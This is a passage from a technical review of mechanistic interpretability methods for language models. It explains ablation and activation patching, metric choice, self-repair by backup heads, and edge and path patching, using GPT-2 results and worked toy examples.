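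Zhang and Nanda checked the noisy runs for signs that the noise had disrupted the model's internal workings. On normal IOI prompts, the Name Movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made them attend just as strongly to the other name. Adding noise to that word instead split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered all of the lost logit difference after the name swap, but only about half after the noise. So the noise seems to have removed the information and also disturbed the heads that would have used it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

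Li and Janson propose a constant chosen to do as little harm as possible. For a component $\mathcal{A}$ of a model $\mathcal{M}$, it is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, a),\, \mathcal{M}(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x,a)$ is the model's output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this is from the normal output. They start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The constant carries no information about the particular prompt, so if another uninformative replacement does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing.

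They compared six replacements for the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, the middle column below compares the damage from the optimal constant with the damage from each alternative. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched counterfactuals.

| Replacement | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share of this method's damage | Rank correlation with matched counterfactuals |
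|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, most of the damage from zeroing an output is spoofing, since the optimal constant causes only a ninth as much damage. Zeroing also ranks the components quite differently from matched counterfactuals, while the two kinds of mean give similar results. But a lower measured effect isn't necessarily more accurate. The optimal constant can still carry information that all the prompts in the task share, so a head that contributes only the information that a name comes next would show no effect.

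Li and Janson also used such constants in place of Gaussian noise to locate where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, recalls facts. They overwrote the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and restored groups of five attention layers at the last token. Layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the best group with noise recovered 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered less with the constants, averaging 1.7% compared with 7.0% with noise. The effects are therefore more concentrated with the constants, but concentration alone doesn't show which method locates recall correctly. For MLPs in the same model, Zhang and Nanda found peaks two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

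### Removing a number, or only its value

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show how two replacements for the same head can lead to different conclusions. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that N-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. The model usually continues with another number, often a somewhat larger or rounder one. They wanted to know which heads use N to choose that number.

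For each head, the researchers replaced its output with its output from one of two other runs. One run added Gaussian noise to the embedding of N, and the other used a different number for N. In both cases, the rest of the model received the true N. Without the replacement, the model completes the phrase with a number 88.1% of the time.

| Head replaced | Chance of a number, value from the noisy run | Chance of a number, value from a run with another number |
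|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

With the noisy values, the chance of a number falls by 5.6 percentage points for head 5.6 and 4.2 points for head 6.1, so both heads normally write something that makes a number more likely. Replacing N with a different number barely changes the chance, so they write nearly the same thing for every number. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that the two heads help the model recognise that the word before the hyphen is a number.

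The patches also change the relative probabilities the model assigns to different numbers, but only slightly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured this with KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, applied only to the numerical completions. For head 5.6, the divergence was 0.006 with noise and 0.008 with another number. When all heads took their values from a run with another number, it was 3.393. The heads together have a large effect on which number the model outputs, and head 5.6 accounts for very little of that effect.

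The number swap leaves out these two heads, which suits a researcher studying how GPT-2 uses the value of N but not one studying how the model recognises numbers. Noise picks the heads out, but part of the drop could be damage from an embedding that never occurred in training. A counterfactual that replaces N with an ordinary word would test the same idea without this risk. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that swapping the number highlights fewer heads than noise does, but they acknowledge that without knowing the true mechanism, nobody can say conclusively which map is closer to it.

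The Greater-Than task gives some independent support. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the last two digits of the year with "01", head 6.1 did not stand out. When they added noise to those digits instead, restoring head 6.1 noticeably raised the probability of valid years. One would expect this if the head helps to signal "this is a number", because "01" is also a number.

### Breaking the answer and restoring it

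The patches on head 9.9 and in the number test put a foreign value into the original run to see what breaks (noising). The docstring sweep put original values into a changed run to see what they restore (denoising). The two directions give different lists of components when one component's effect depends on another.

The earlier component C needs both of its signals, A and B, in the AND case and only one of them in the OR case. We write 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

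| Patched | AND, breaking | AND, restoring | OR, breaking | OR, restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| B alone | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| A and B | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| C alone | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Patching A and B together reveals them in both arrangements and both directions, but it requires knowing which two components to pair. If their contributions added up, both directions would give the same contribution for each component, so a difference is a sign that the components interact.

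Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the two words together by raising "Prize". If the counterfactual prompt consists of random words, breaking finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, since the model needs all of them to give the answer. Restoring finds only the neuron, because its stored value already includes the result of the earlier steps and brings back the answer while the head and the embeddings are still wrong.

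Restoring therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, a point through which all the necessary information passes, while breaking finds every part necessary for the answer. A late component that restores the whole answer may have computed little of it.

The choice of counterfactual can reduce the disagreement. When two prompts differ in many respects, restoring one component rarely recovers the answer, while breaking one often damages something. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes, such as changing a single name, for finding components. To check a finished circuit, they recommend switching off everything outside it and using a wide range of changes that covers every variable the circuit is supposed to use.

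### Choosing a metric

In the restoring direction, researchers usually express the result as a share of the gap between the two runs:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

where LD is the logit difference. A value of 1 means that the patch restored it completely, and 0 that it had no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric most when several disagree, but they point out a way in which it can mislead. On the counterfactual input the model strongly prefers the wrong name. A patch that merely damages the model makes it less sure of either name, which brings the logit difference closer to zero and looks like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately exposes this.

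When a head's effect is measured as a change in probability, it depends on the starting probability. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and nothing else changes, the probability of "Mary" rises from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 27% to 73%. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed heads that work against the right answer when they measured probability. After they changed the second "John" to "Mary", GPT-2 small gave the original answer a probability of only 3% on average, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Their detection threshold was a drop of 2.7 points, so they missed head 11.10, one of the two Negative Name Movers, which lowered the probability by 2.2 points. When they replaced all three names, the starting probability was 0.05% and they missed both Negative Name Movers. They detected both heads in each experiment when they used the logit difference,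 because it has no lower limit.

The same problem would be smaller in the breaking direction, where the model initially gives the right name a probability of about 49%, so the metric has to suit the direction.

KL divergence compares the full output distribution with that of the original run. It counts any difference as damage, so the effects of a helpful head and a harmful one can't cancel out. However, it also responds to changes unrelated to the task, such as those in the probability of words that aren't names. Accuracy, by contrast, misses any change too small to alter the model's top choice. If several heads each contribute a little, it may show an effect only for the one that happens to change that choice.

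Averaging too early can hide effects, even with a suitable metric. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that a patch may raise the loss on some prompts and lower it on others, leaving the average unchanged. They recommend taking the size of the difference on each prompt before averaging. The signed average still shows whether a head helps or hurts overall, but it can't establish that switching off the head made no difference.

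### When other heads make up for the loss

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three Name Movers, the logit difference on the IOI task fell by only 5%, though they had expected the answer to depend heavily on these heads. They then measured again which heads affected the logits and found others that now copied the right name. They called the eight strongest Backup Name Mover Heads.

Before the intervention, four of the eight heads behaved much like Name Movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied them, one attended to the first "John", and one appeared to follow the subjects of clauses. The remaining heads contributed more after the loss, which distinguishes this from plain redundancy. In a majority vote among five identical components, for example, losing one leaves the result the same even though the others haven't changed.

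Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and found a larger drop, 0.28 from a starting logit difference of 2.57, or about 11%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the original study started from a much higher value, 3.56, and Wang and colleagues replaced components with template means where Gong and colleagues set them to zero. In both studies, most of the logit difference remained. When Gong and colleagues also switched off the eight backup heads, the combined effect was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

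Later work calls this phenomenon self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in ordinary text, using several families of models. They first calculated how much each head contributed to the logit of the correct next token through its direct edge alone, and then replaced the head's output with its value on unrelated text. If nothing later responded, the logit would change by the change in this direct effect. They defined the rest as self-repair:

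$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and switching it off lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the repair was rarely complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70% repair from McGrath and colleagues (2023), who named the "Hydra effect" and switched off whole layers. At that rate, a head's measured effect would be about 30% of its real contribution, which is often still enough to notice. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair for individual heads varied widely from one token to the next, so no fixed percentage can correct an individual measurement. Sometimes the model predicted the right token better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relation between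 that effect and the result of switching them off.

Part of the repair needs no other head or MLP at all. Layer normalisation divides the final stream by a scale $S$, which depends on the stream's length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, because the head was writing in much the same direction as the other components. The new scale $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, and every remaining contribution grows. For a head that affects only the final stream,

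$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the logit was 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30. With a lost direct effect of 0.5, the second term subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

The choice of replacement affects this too. Rushing and Nanda examined one late head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 90.66% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its value from other text, 98.75% when they used the mean and 100% when they used zero. For another head in the last layer, replacing the output with zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it. They estimate that changes in scale might account for about 30% of self-repair.

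They traced another part to a few MLP neurons that partly erase what earlier heads write. When a head stops writing, these neurons have less to erase. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. McDougall and colleagues (2023) described a similar process in GPT-2 small, where a head suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting. Switching off the Name Movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", which in turn weakens the suppression.

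It is less clear why models learn to do this. Wang and colleagues guessed that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards a model for coping without them. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences and found that self-repair after the loss of head 9.9 increased steadily until it shifted abruptly. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit created more backup heads, but calls for further work. The increase is compatible with the dropout explanation but can't by itself distinguish dropout from other causes.

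Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a component goes off. In their account, some later components push against a signal all the time, and removing the signal removes the push. Switching off a component can't test this, because it compares only two states, and a sudden switch and a gradual response can both produce the same pair of measurements. They therefore changed the signal in steps. If a component has activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the counterfactual, they set it to

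$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}(a' - a)$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the counterfactual value. In the earlier example with two names, the activations are 6 and 4. Replacing the 6 with their mean, 5, gives a dose of 0, while replacing it with zero gives a dose of −5, far beyond the counterfactual. The usual replacements therefore remove different amounts of the signal, and the amount removed by zeroing varies from prompt to prompt.

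Ahmad and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal from these neurons between doses of 1 and −1, weakening it and then reversing it. They then measured the contributions of 81 later components (neurons and other directions), chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Of the 81, 68 responded roughly along a straight line, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at the doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. As the dose fell, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from lowering the verdict's score by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9.

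A straight line is hard to reconcile with a backup that stays idle until something fails. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed a line, and all seven worked against the signal. However, the lines describe averages over prompts, so responses at single tokens could still be irregular, as Rushing and Nanda observed. The lines also flatten out beyond a dose of −1, and setting an output to zero can easily amount to a dose in that range.

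The two studies also disagree about layer normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the repair they checked to it. Different metrics may explain part of the gap. Rescaling multiplies the existing score, so it changes a larger score by more. Rushing and Nanda measured the full logit of one token, which is usually much larger than the difference between two answers that Ahmad and colleagues measured.

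Switching off one head at a time underestimates the main heads' effects and can miss the backups. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each remaining head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already off, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. They tested how well this ranking separates the eight known backups from the other heads, using the three Name Movers as the main heads. It scored 0.941 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.603 for ranking the heads by their effect in the intact model.

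To check that this depends on which heads are missing, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at similar depths to the Name Movers that did as much damage when removed. Using the 16 best matches as the main heads gave an average score of 0.40, no better than chance. They also removed the Name Movers while holding the highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs, and the logit difference dropped sharply. The method won't find the backups unless the researcher already knows the main heads.

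## Switching off a single edge

Patching a head's outgoing edges one at a time can show which later components passed its effect on, which patching its whole output can't. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that two components can each matter to a task even when the connection between them doesn't.

### One sender and one receiver

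Call the component that writes the sender $s$ and the component that reads it the receiver $r$. To switch off the edge between them, the researcher exchanges one term in the receiver's input $x^{(r)}$, the sender's output $o_s$, for a replacement $o'_s$:

$$\tilde{x}^{(r)} = x^{(r)} - o_s + o'_s$$

Every other component that reads $s$ still receives $o_s$, and everything from the receiver onwards recomputes as usual. The measured effect therefore includes all the consequences of the receiver's new output, but nothing that the sender does through other edges. (Following just one of the receiver's onward connections means patching a longer path.)

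Switching off all of a sender's outgoing edges in the same run gives every reader $o'_s$, which is the same as patching the node. *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post about the AutoCircuit library, uses this equivalence to relate edge patching to node patching. The equivalence holds only if all the edges carry the same replacement. Li and Janson's method meets this condition because it uses one optimal constant per sender, rather than one per edge, and passes it to every reader whose edge is off.

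As with whole heads, the replacement can be zero, a mean or a counterfactual value, and the choice can determine whether an edge seems to matter. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program instead of training, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter "x". An attention head in its second layer reads the input embedding directly but uses only the part that encodes position. Patching this edge with a counterfactual value has no effect because the position encoding is the same on every prompt. Patching it with zero removes the position information, which the model needs, so the edge seems to matter. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

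If the receiver is an attention head, the researcher also has to choose between its query, key and value inputs. In an unpatched run, the three inputs at a given position are the same vector. Once a researcher patches one of them, they differ, and the head computes

$$q_i = \tilde{x}_i^{(Q)} W_Q, \qquad k_j = \tilde{x}_j^{(K)} W_K, \qquad v_j = \tilde{x}_j^{(V)} W_V$$

Patching an edge into the query at the last token changes only where the head attends from that token. Patching an edge into the key at position $j$ changes how strongly position $j$ and all later positions attend to $j$ and, through the softmax, the weights they give to other positions. Patching an edge into the value at $j$ changes what the head copies from $j$ but not the attention pattern. None of these patches affects the other heads in the layer, although they normally read the same vector.

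### A worked example

A two-component network that uses single numbers instead of vectors is enough to show the difference between nodes and edges. The first component computes $f_0(x) = 2x$. Adding this to the stream gives $A = f_0(x) + x$. The second component computes $f_1(a) = a^2$, and the network outputs $f_1(A) + A$. The original input is $x = 1$. The counterfactual input is $x = 0$, which makes every value in the network 0, so every replacement value is also 0.

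On the original input, $f_0$ gives 2, $A$ is 3, $f_1$ gives 9 and the output is 12. The 2 from $f_0$ goes into both $f_1$ and the final sum, which contains $A$.

Switching off the node $f_0$ removes the 2 from both readers, so $A$ falls to 1, $f_1$ gives 1, and the output is $1 + 1 = 2$.

Switching off only the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ changes the input of $f_1$ to $3 - 2 + 0 = 1$, so $f_1$ gives 1. The final sum still receives the original $A$, so the output is $1 + 3 = 4$.

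Switching off only the edge from $f_0$ to the output leaves $f_1$ with an input of 3, so $f_1$ still outputs 9. The rest of the final sum becomes $3 - 2 + 0 = 1$, and the output is $9 + 1 = 10$.

| Switched off | Input to $f_1$ | Output of $f_1$ | $A$ in the final sum | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 9 | 3 | 12 | |
| Node $f_0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −10 |
| Edge $f_0 \to f_1$ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −8 |
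| Edge $f_0 \to$ output | 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | −2 |
| Edge $x \to f_1$ | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | −5 |
| Edges $f_0 \to f_1$ and $x \to f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −9 |

The effects of the two edges out of $f_0$, −8 and −2, add up to the node's effect of −10. So four fifths of $f_0$'s effect on the output goes through $f_1$, which we couldn't have learned from patching the node alone.

The two edges' effects sum to the node's effect here because the network adds the contributions from the two routes. If it multiplied $f_1(A)$ by $A$ instead, the original output would be 27, the two edges would have effects of −24 and −18, and the node would have an effect of −26.

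### Edges that depend on each other

The last two rows of the table concern the edges into $f_1$. The edge from $x$ to $f_1$ is a skip connection, which carries the original input past $f_0$. Cutting it alone changes the output by −5, and cutting the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ alone changes the output by −8. Cutting both changes the output by −9, whereas the separate effects sum to −13.

The reason is in the square. With both edges intact, $f_1$ computes

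$$(2 + 1)^2 = 2^2 + 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 1 + 1^2 = 4 + 4 + 1$$

The middle term needs both inputs, so cutting either edge removes it. Adding the two separate effects counts those 4 points twice.

An edge's effect therefore depends on which other edges are still on. In the intact network, cutting the edge from $x$ to $f_1$ lowers the output by 5. If the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ is already off, cutting the edge from $x$ to $f_1$ lowers the output by only 1, from 4 to 3. A researcher who tests each edge in the intact network and then removes all the weak ones has not measured any edge's effect in the network that remains.

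Cutting one edge at a time can also underestimate an edge's importance. If either of two edges is enough for the receiver, as in the OR case for whole components, cutting only one has no effect. A ranking of single edges would put both at the bottom, but discarding both would break the network.

Attention heads are especially prone to such interactions because they multiply values by attention weights that depend on queries and keys. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.2 on "John", and that full attention to "Mary" would change the logit difference by 5 and full attention to "John" by −5. The head contributes $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 5 = 3$. Patching an edge into the head's query so that it attends to both names equally reduces this contribution to 0, as does patching an edge into its values so that it copies nothing that distinguishes the names. Each patch alone lowers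 the head's contribution by 3, and applying both lowers it by 3 rather than 6.

Language models show the same gap between single edges and sets of edges. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections. For IOI, switching off all the edges of the resulting circuits left a median accuracy of 0.52 across eight models, compared with 0.98 after switching off the same number of random edges. Yet the median share of the circuits' edges that mattered individually was 15%, and it was 0% in circuits from models without the further training. The exact shares depend on how large an effect has to be to count, but a search would have discarded most of the edges in these circuits if it kept only those with a clear individual effect.

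GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which form about 528 million pairs, so testing every combination isn't feasible. Testing only pairs would also miss groups of three edges that can replace one another. Researchers instead remove edges one at a time from a network that is already partly switched off, as ACDC does, or choose the whole set together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) take the second approach in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, arguing that scoring edges separately ignores the effect of other edges being present or absent.

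They also measured how much this matters for the edges in their circuits. On four tasks in GPT-2 small, they removed each of these edges once from the full model and once from the circuit. The two effects were almost linearly related, and every edge that was important in the full model was also important in the circuit. Some edges had no effect in the full model but a small one in the circuit, perhaps because the full model had backups that the circuit lacked. So a single-edge test in the full model seems to find the strongest edges reliably but to be less informative about weak ones. However, the comparison covered only edges the method had selected, so it gives no evidence about pairs of redundant edges that the method left out.

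### Layer normalisation

In the toy network a receiver takes the plain sum as its input, but in a transformer it normalises the sum first. Replacing one sender's term therefore changes the standard deviation $\sigma$ that the receiver divides by, which rescales every other sender's contribution.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the stream has only two numbers and the receiver divides the vector by its length. One sender writes $(3, 0)$ and another writes $(0, 4)$. Their sum, $(3, 4)$, has length 5, so the receiver reads $(0.6, 0.8)$. If a researcher replaces the first sender's output with zero, the sum becomes $(0, 4)$, which has length 4, and the receiver reads $(0, 1)$. The second number has increased by a quarter, although the second sender's output is unchanged.

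The researcher can instead freeze the scale, changing the sum but still dividing by the original 5. The receiver's input is then $(0, 0.8)$. If the receiver uses only the second number, patching the edge has no effect when the scale is frozen. Recomputing the scale does produce an effect, because it changes the second number even though the sender added nothing to it.

Recomputing the scale shows what the receiver would do if it were given this input. Freezing the scale comes closer to measuring the information that the sender supplies, and it makes the senders' contributions to the normalised vector add up exactly, although the receiver may still combine them nonlinearly. A drawback of freezing is that the receiver gets a vector of length 0.8, whereas in normal operation this simplified normalisation always gives it one of length 1.

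Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to this rescaling. To keep a model closer to its normal operation, they suggest freezing the normalisation during ablation or patching narrower routes instead of whole components. An edge patch already limits the problem somewhat, because at first it changes the scale for only one receiver, while a node patch changes it for every later component at once.

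Gong and colleagues tested whether rescaling could have distorted their search for backup heads in GPT-2 small. Freezing the scale slightly improved how well their ranking separated the known backups from other heads, raising the score from 0.941 to 0.983. Freezing the mean as well gave 0.978. The backups kept 81% of the growth in their effects that followed the loss of the Name Movers, so rescaling explains at most a small part of that growth. For the other heads, average growth fell from about zero to slightly negative, which made the backups stand out more.

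The same choice arises in gradient-based estimates of an edge's effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats the scale $\sigma$ as a constant, because ordinary gradients include the compensation from rescaling and so underestimate the component's effect. An estimate that freezes $\sigma$ can therefore disagree with a patch that recomputes it, even if both are done correctly.

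### Patching many edges in one run

Ordinary transformer code can't patch an edge directly, because it keeps only a running sum at each position and gives every head in a layer the same input. Edge patching requires keeping each component's output separately and computing a different sum for each receiver.

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) wrote each receiver's input in GPT-2 small as an explicit sum of all earlier outputs, with a mask that determines which terms to replace. *How To Do Patching Fast* credits them with the method and describes an efficient two-step version.

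1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and store every sender's output. To patch with zeros, this run isn't needed.
2. Run the model on the original input and store every sender's output in a second list as the run proceeds. At each receiver, subtract the second list from the first, multiply each sender's difference by its mask value, and add the results to the receiver's input.

In symbols, the receiver's input becomes

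$$\tilde{x}^{(r)} = x^{(r)} + \sum_{s \text{ before } r} m_{s \to r}\,(o'_s - o_s)$$

where $m_{s \to r}$ is 1 for an edge that is off and 0 for one that is on. (Li and colleagues and Bhaskar and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which 1 keeps the edge.) With a single mask value set to 1, this is the formula for one edge. With many, it patches all of them in one forward pass, because every sender has finished before its receivers need the result.

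When several edges are off, $o_s$ must be the sender's output in the current run, which earlier patches may already have changed. In the toy network, if a researcher cuts both the edge from $x$ to $f_0$ and the edge from $f_0$ to the output, the first cut makes $f_0$ give 0, so the second removes nothing and the network's output is 2. Code that used $f_0$'s output of 2 from the unpatched run would subtract it from a sum that no longer contained it, and return 0.

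The usual alternative attaches hooks to the model, small functions that intercept and overwrite values. Miller and colleagues compared the two approaches by running ACDC on a two-layer model with half a million parameters. The official hook-based code was much slower, and its speed depended heavily on how many edges the circuit included. The mask version, AutoCircuit, took about the same time however many edges were included, because it computes the full sum even when most of the masks are zero. Part of its speed advantage came from a separate optimisation, reusing the results of early layers when only later ones change.

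The method requires the receiver's input to be a plain sum before normalisation. GPT-2 and most current models meet this condition because they normalise a copy of the stream before each component reads it. According to Ferrando and colleagues, early transformers normalised at the output of each block. That rescales the stream itself, so a sender's original output no longer appears as a separate term in what later components read. The method also fails if researchers count a route through an MLP as part of the direct connection between two heads, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI, because the change that reaches the receiver is then more than the difference in the sender's output.

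### What it costs

Each of the two lists holds one vector for each sender at each token of each prompt. In GPT-2 small, that is 157 vectors of 768 numbers per token. For a 16-token prompt at four bytes per number, one list takes 7.7 megabytes and both take about 15, compared with 0.05 megabytes for the ordinary residual stream. A batch of 100 prompts needs 1.5 gigabytes, which fits easily in the memory of one GPU.

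Larger models have more senders and longer vectors. Llama-3-8B has 1,057 senders that each output a vector of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, the two lists take about 280 megabytes for one 16-token prompt and 28 gigabytes for 100 prompts, while the model's weights take about 16 gigabytes. Smaller batches reduce the memory for the lists in proportion. If fixed constants replace the counterfactual values, the first list needs only one vector per sender.

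Computing all the sums also takes time, because it requires one multiplication per edge for each number in the vector. In GPT-2 small, that is about 25 million multiplications per token, compared with about 120 million for a normal forward pass, which needs roughly one per parameter. In Llama-3-8B, with separate keys and values for each head, the sums need about 6.5 billion multiplications per token, nearly as many as a normal forward pass. The code also has to normalise 36 different inputs in each attention layer of GPT-2 small, instead of one.

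A mask can also take a value between 0 and 1, which gives the receiver a mixture of the original and replacement outputs. This lets researchers adjust all the masks gradually by training. Training uses far more memory, because the computer has to keep intermediate results to calculate gradients. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks for CodeLlama-13B, a model with about 3.9 million edges, in runs of around 35 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 processors with 600 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Storing the original and replacement outputs for one of their 64-token prompts would take only about 2 gigabytes. A typical run on GPT-2 small took 45 minutes on a single processor.

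Patching a thousand edges together therefore takes about as much compute as patching one, but measuring their effects separately takes a thousand runs. Measuring every edge takes 32,491 runs for GPT-2 small and about 1.6 million for Llama-3-8B, and more if the edges are split by token position. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that this scales poorly with model size, and for large models researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients instead.

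## Switching off a longer path through several components

An edge patch introduces a change into a component through one connection. The change can then spread along every path out of that component, so the measured effect includes all of them. Path patching confines the change to a chosen chain of components.

The term "path patching" has more than one meaning. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to measure one head's effect on a set of later components. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths from the input to the output. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as replacing the value on a single edge, which is ordinary edge patching.

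### Four forward passes

Wang and colleagues start from an original input, a counterfactual input, one attention head as the sender, and one or more receivers. A receiver is the query, key or value of a later head, or the residual stream after the last layer. The procedure has four forward passes.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the original input and store its activations.
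3. Run it on the original input again, with the sender's output replaced by the counterfactual value and every other head frozen at its original output. The MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Save the value that each receiver would take in this run.
4. Run it on the original input once more and put the saved values into the receivers. Everything after them recomputes as usual. Compare the logit difference with that of the normal run.

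Freezing the other heads in the third pass stops the change from reaching a receiver through an intermediate head. The fourth pass unfreezes those heads, so later heads can respond to the receiver. It also restores the sender's original output, so the change enters only at the receivers. If the receiver is the final residual stream, only normalisation and the unembedding follow it, so the fourth pass gives the same logits as the third.

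Each sender needs its own third and fourth passes, while all senders share the first two. Finding which of the 108 heads in layers 0 to 8 affect the query of head 9.9 therefore takes 216 passes for each batch of prompts, plus the two shared passes. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

With several receivers, the procedure leaves out some interactions between them. For example, if the receivers are the queries of heads 9.9 and 10.0, the saved query for 10.0 comes from a run in which 9.9 was frozen, so it doesn't reflect the change in 9.9's output. When Wang and colleagues wanted to include such interactions, they patched the senders' whole outputs instead.

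### Routes through MLPs

Wang and colleagues call the result a direct effect, but it includes routes through MLPs as well as the direct edge, because the MLPs recompute in the third pass and can carry the sender's change to the receiver. For example, the MLPs of layers 7 and 8 lie between a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 9. The change can skip both, pass through either one, or pass through both, which makes four routes. Each additional MLP doubles the number, so a head in layer 9 has 8 routes to the logits and a head in layer 0 has 4,096.

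To patch only the edge, the researcher would have to freeze the MLPs as well, and the two experiments can give opposite results. Suppose a head writes along a direction that the receiver doesn't read, and an MLP between them converts this signal into one that the receiver does read. Patching the edge has no effect, while the four-pass procedure finds a strong connection. Leaving the MLPs unfrozen is reasonable for a map of attention heads, since it treats the MLPs as part of the connections between heads. But an arrow between two heads on such a map doesn't mean that the receiver can read the sender's output directly.

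### One path in a three-layer network

Adding a third component to the toy network shows how patching a path differs from patching an edge. As before, $f_0(x) = 2x$, $A = f_0(x) + x$ and $f_1(a) = a^2$. Now let $B = f_1(A) + A$ and $f_2(b) = 3b$, so that the network's output is $f_2(B) + B$. With the original input $x = 1$, $A$ is 3, $f_1$ gives 9, $B$ is 12, $f_2$ gives 36 and the output is 48. With the counterfactual input $x = 0$, every value is 0.

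To switch off only the path $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to f_2 \to$ output, the researcher calculates how much each component's output would change and passes that change to the next component alone. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, use this calculation. For a path through components $a$, $b$ and $c$ with original inputs $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$, and a counterfactual input $x'_a$, the changes are

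$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a)$$
$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$
$$\Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

In the toy network, $f_0$ changes by $0 - 2 = -2$. This changes $f_1$ by $(3-2)^2 - 9 = -8$, which changes $f_2$ by $3(12-8) - 36 = -24$. Only this last change goes into the final sum, which still includes the original 9 from $f_1$, so the output falls from 48 to 24.

| Switched off | Value of $f_1$ sent to $f_2$ | Value of $f_1$ sent to the output | Output | Change |
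|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 9 | 48 | |
| Edge $f_0 \to f_1$ | 1 | 1 | 16 | −32 |
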